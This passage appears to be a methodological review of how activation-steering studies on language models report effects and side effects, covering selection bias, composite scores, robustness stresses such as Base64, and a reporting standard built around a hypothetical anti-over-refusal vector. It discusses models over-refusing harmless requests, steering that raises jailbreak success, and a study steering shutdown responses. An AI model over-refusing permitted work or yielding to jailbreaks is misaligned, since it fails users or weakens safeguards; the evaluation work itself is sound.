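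Removing collapsed answers, which are gibberish, can hide damage too. *Look Before You Steer* drops them before it calculates the refusal rate. If 40 of 100 answers collapse and 54 of the other 60 are refusals, the refusal rate is 90% with the filter and 54% without it. The filter is defensible, since gibberish is neither a refusal nor a useful answer, but readers need to know what share of answers it removed.

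Averaging over benchmarks can hide a loss on most of them. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows an average loss of 2 points across four tests of general ability. One method it tests, ITI, steers a model along a direction learned by a classifier. With ITI, Llama-2-13B-Chat lost between 2.4 and 3.0 points on three of the tests and gained 1.4 on the fourth, averaged over eight target behaviours. The average loss of 1.7 points is within the limit, though each of the three losses exceeds it.

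A single score for the target effect can be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Suppose methods A and B both reduce how often a model flatters users, but also lower its accuracy in maths. The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduces the flattery rate at four levels of lost maths accuracy.

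| Maths accuracy lost | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 14 |
| 3 points | 16 | 22 |
| 5 points | 22 | 24 |
| 8 points | 30 | 21 |

When each method uses its own best setting, A beats B by 30 points to 24. If maths accuracy can fall by at most 3 points, B beats A by 22 to 16. Both rankings are valid, and A is still the better choice for a developer who can accept an 8-point loss. A report that gives only the results at the best settings doesn't show that the ranking depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable.

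*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports each competing method's best result from several strengths, chosen separately for each model and task, which seems generous to the competitors. In some cases, stronger steering sharply lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback, a test of general answer quality. When the best strength differs between two tasks, the best scores come from different settings, and no single deployed model would achieve both.

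Developers can also hold the intended effect fixed and compare the side effects. In the table, reducing flattery by 22 points lowers maths accuracy by 5 points with A and 3 with B. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) makes a similar comparison for compressed models, using the accuracy lost when each reaches a fixed fraction of its own strongest effect. Models compared at the same fraction can therefore have effects of different sizes. The procedure also excludes runs in which the uncompressed model loses too much accuracy at every fraction tried, so the pooled result leaves out the cases where steering did the most damage.

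### The best of nine noisy settings

Suppose a developer tests nine coefficients on 100 prompts each, and every coefficient really produces the desired behaviour half the time. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The largest of nine independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.485 standard errors, so the highest-scoring coefficient will appear to work about 57% of the time on average, but will average 50% on new prompts.

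Testing every coefficient on the same prompts reduces this bias because the errors become correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 3.7 points. Measured losses have the opposite bias, since the setting with the smallest measured loss usually does more damage than it appears to. This may partly explain why only 9 of Raj's 24 settings survived at the strictest budget.

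The same problem affects public rankings of language models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which ranks 173 models on 500 programming tasks, was about 0.9 points too high at 79.2%. To estimate the bias, they repeatedly drew a smaller sample of the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the result down, because smaller samples are noisier. To test this correction, they picked a winner on half the tasks and rescored it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

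The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. In the example with nine coefficients and independent errors, keeping it below 1 point would take about 5,500 prompts per coefficient. Retesting only the chosen coefficient on new prompts would take far fewer. *Playing Devil's Advocate* separates tuning from testing in this way, although 12% to 15% of its test questions had also appeared in tuning.

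Readers also need to know how many settings the developer tried. With 160 independent settings instead of nine, the largest error in a setting's favor averages about 2.7 standard errors. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports comparing 160 configurations on its training data. It fixed its choice before the validation and held-out tests, so luck in the search could not inflate those results.

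### Eleven side effects in one score

Yang and colleagues combine eleven side effects into one score. An AI judge rates fluency and relevance to the question from 0 to 2. Five more measures cover knowledge, maths, language understanding, instruction following and truthfulness. Two cover social bias, and the last two are the share of harmful requests that succeed and the share of harmless ones that the model refuses. For each measure they calculate

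d = (score without steering − score with steering)/range

and reverse the sign if a lower score is better, so a positive d always means damage. The range is 2 for the judge's ratings and 1 for everything else. The composite is the plain average of the eleven values, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range.

One study compared intervention methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its main baseline was a short prompt written by another language model. In both models, any activation method with a stronger target effect than prompting also had a higher composite cost.

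Prompting still isn't the best choice for everyone, because A-PSR, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers at every layer, had a stronger effect. On 50 text concepts in the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.41 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered relevance by 0.20. Prompting raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04. A developer who needs the stronger effect might accept the larger drop in relevance. The researchers also ran all single-layer methods at layer 20, and some might have done better at another layer.

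Equal weighting assumes that losing a tenth of the range is equally bad on every measure. If steering raises the success rate of harmful requests from 5% to 60% and changes nothing else, the composite is 0.05, the same as if all eleven measures had worsened by 5% of their range. Improvements also cancel damage. If a model starts refusing an extra 50% of harmful requests and an extra 50% of harmless ones, the two changes add up to zero.

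Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose method X raises the success rate of harmful requests by 20 points, and method Y lowers five ability scores by 6 points each. With equal weights, X has a composite of 0.018 and Y has 0.027, so X looks better. If the success rate of harmful requests counts five times as much as any other measure, X's composite becomes 0.067 and Y's becomes 0.020, so Y looks better.

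To test how much their conclusion depends on the weights, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten on the combination of effect and side effects in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures were 89% and 92%. The result for prompting is fairly robust, but the test doesn't cover the ranking of the other methods, which did depend on the measure. The ranking by refusals of harmless requests had little or negative correlation with the rankings by most other measures.

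Some weak interventions improved off-target scores. When the researchers reversed the steering direction in the smaller model, some MMLU gains disappeared or became losses. The direction wouldn't matter if any small disturbance helped, so they suspect a specific link between the steered concept and the tested ability. However, the sweep covers many methods and strengths, so luck could explain a few gains that merely disappeared. Either way, a report should list such gains separately, because they offset damage elsewhere when scores are averaged.

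### One strength under changing conditions

Ding and colleagues test whether a strength chosen once still works when the inputs change. They set aside calibration questions from several datasets and measure how likely the steered model is to give the target answer at each candidate strength. They then take a fixed quantile across the datasets and choose the strength with the highest value. When scores are close, they prefer a stable stretch of the curve to an isolated spike. They use the chosen strength in every later test. Because they choose it by benefit alone, any loss of ability shows up only afterward.

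Each method then faces three tests:

- **Control:** the target answer has a probability of at least 70%, at least 15 points more than without steering. There are further limits on accuracy and variation.
- **Ability:** the average loss on four general benchmarks is at most 2 points.
- **Robustness:** the probability of the target answer keeps at least 80% of its original value under every stress.

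The six stresses include giving the model a role, renaming the answers from A and B to 1 and 2, translating the questions into Chinese, and encoding them in Base64, which turns text into a random-looking string. Two methods were tested under all six stresses on four models, with refusal as the target. CAA is the usual difference-of-means method.

| Method | Passed control | Passed ability | Passed robustness |
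|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| ITI | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Pass/fail verdicts leave out a lot. ITI raised Gemma 7B's accuracy on the refusal questions from 32% to 74%, but it failed the control test, partly because the average probability of the target answer was only 64%.

The one pass for robustness is also weaker than it looks, because dividing by the starting value favours a method that achieved little to begin with. CAA's probability on Gemma 7B fell from 0.58 to 0.48 in the worst case, which is 83% of its original value. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, which is 66% of its original value, and CAA failed the test. Both worst-case values are near chance, which is 0.5 with two possible answers.

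Base64 was the worst stress, or tied for worst, in all eight cases. These fairly small models may have been unable to read the encoded questions. Comparing each steered model with the unsteered one under the same stress would show whether the encoding or the steering was at fault, but the robustness score doesn't include this comparison. The reported refusal accuracies also move in steps of 2 points, which suggests the test used only about 50 questions, so many verdicts near a pass mark could change with a new sample.

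### Miscalibration and side effects

A method can miss its target by changing the right thing by the wrong amount, or by changing something else. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measures these two errors separately. The researchers asked language models to rewrite texts, and scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. The steering error is the distance between the requested scores and the actual ones. Miscalibration is the part of this error along the direction of the requested change, divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect score is the part at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change.

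Suppose a user asks a model to make a text harder to read by 0.4 without changing its formality, but the model raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, or 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The side-effect score is the change in formality divided by the size of the total change, √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so it is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71.

Adjusting the strength of an intervention can't fix everything. Suppose a stronger intervention would move the text further along the same line. Raising both values by 0.4 would remove the miscalibration, but the side-effect score would stay at 0.71 and the total error would grow from 0.32 to 0.40. Raising both by 0.2 gives the smallest total error, 0.28. To lower the side-effect score, the developer needs an intervention that moves the text in a different direction.

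Larger Llama models were better calibrated, but even the best had a median side-effect score of 0.72. Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a simpler task that involved only reading difficulty and formality. The table shows average errors for different training goals.

| Error that training reduced | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
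|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Miscalibration only | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Side effects only | 0.39 | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Total steering error | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Training against either error alone made the other worse. The original model's side-effect score is low partly because it copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects. A report should therefore always give the side effects next to the intended effect. The two error scores also cover only the measured attributes, so a rewrite that introduced a factual error could still score perfectly.

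### A reporting standard

A good report centers on a table of effects and side effects at every strength. *Genesis Steering* (2026) includes such tables. In Llama 3.1 8B, one vector meant to increase refusals produced refusal rates of 26%, 54%, 96% and 93% at four doses, each reported with a standard error. The paper also gives the share of degenerate answers at each dose, which reached 8% at the highest. A random direction produced refusal rates of only 16% to 18%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the rise.

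The next table does the same for a hypothetical steering vector that stops a chat model from refusing harmless requests. It gives results at each dose for 1,000 harmless requests, 1,000 harmful ones and 2,000 maths problems, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Dose (η) | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Change in maths accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% (17.6 to 22.6) | 2.0% (1.3 to 3.1) | 0 |
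| 0.05 | 14% (12.0 to 16.3) | 2.2% (1.5 to 3.3) | −0.2 (−1.1 to 0.7) |
| 0.10 | 8% (6.5 to 9.8) | 2.5% (1.7 to 3.7) | −0.6 (−1.8 to 0.6) |
| 0.15 | 5% (3.8 to 6.5) | 4.5% (3.4 to 6.0) | −1.9 (−3.4 to −0.4) |
| 0.20 | 6% (4.7 to 7.6) | 9.0% (7.4 to 10.9) | −5.0 (−6.9 to −3.1) |

The full report has nine items. Its controls match off-target KL, following Luo and colleagues. It includes a prompting baseline because prompting is hard to beat. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that prompting had the highest mean score of any method on AxBench, 0.894.

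| Item | Reason | Entry for the invented vector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole curve with intervals | One point, or a sweep that stops early, can hide damage | The table above, which continues past the best dose |
| Dose scale | A raw coefficient means little in another layer or model | η from 0 to 0.20 at layer 16, with an off-target KL of 0.04 nats at η = 0.10 |
| Selection rule and data | The best of several settings is partly lucky | Five doses at one layer. Fewest harmless refusals, provided the intervals stay below 4% for harmful answers and above −2 points for maths |
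| Frozen operating point | New data remove the luck | η = 0.10. On new data, 9% of harmless requests refused, 2.6% of harmful ones answered (1.8 to 3.8), maths −0.7 points (−1.9 to 0.5) |
| Matched controls | Any push of this size might change refusals | The best of 400 control vectors lowered harmless refusals by 4 points, compared with 11 for the real one |
| Protected and unprotected measures | The limits cover only the protected ones | Protected: harmful answers and maths. Unprotected: jailbreak success rose from 30% to 41% |
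| Subgroup results | An average can hide who still gets refused | Harmless refusals fell from 45% to 38% for medical questions, and from 17% to 5% for the rest |
| Prompting baseline | A simpler method may work as well | With an instruction, 11% of harmless requests refused, 2.1% of harmful ones answered, jailbreak success 31% |
| Costs not measured | Readers may take a missing cost for zero | Other languages, long conversations, customers' own instructions, users' trust |

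The vector stayed within both of its limits on new data, but the developer shouldn't use it. It makes jailbreaks succeed 11 points more often, while a simple instruction achieves most of the benefit with almost no increase in jailbreak success. The vector also does little for people with medical questions, who face the most refusals. If the developer tries again, the protected suite should include jailbreak success. The next version will also need a fresh test set, because the results on this one have influenced the design.
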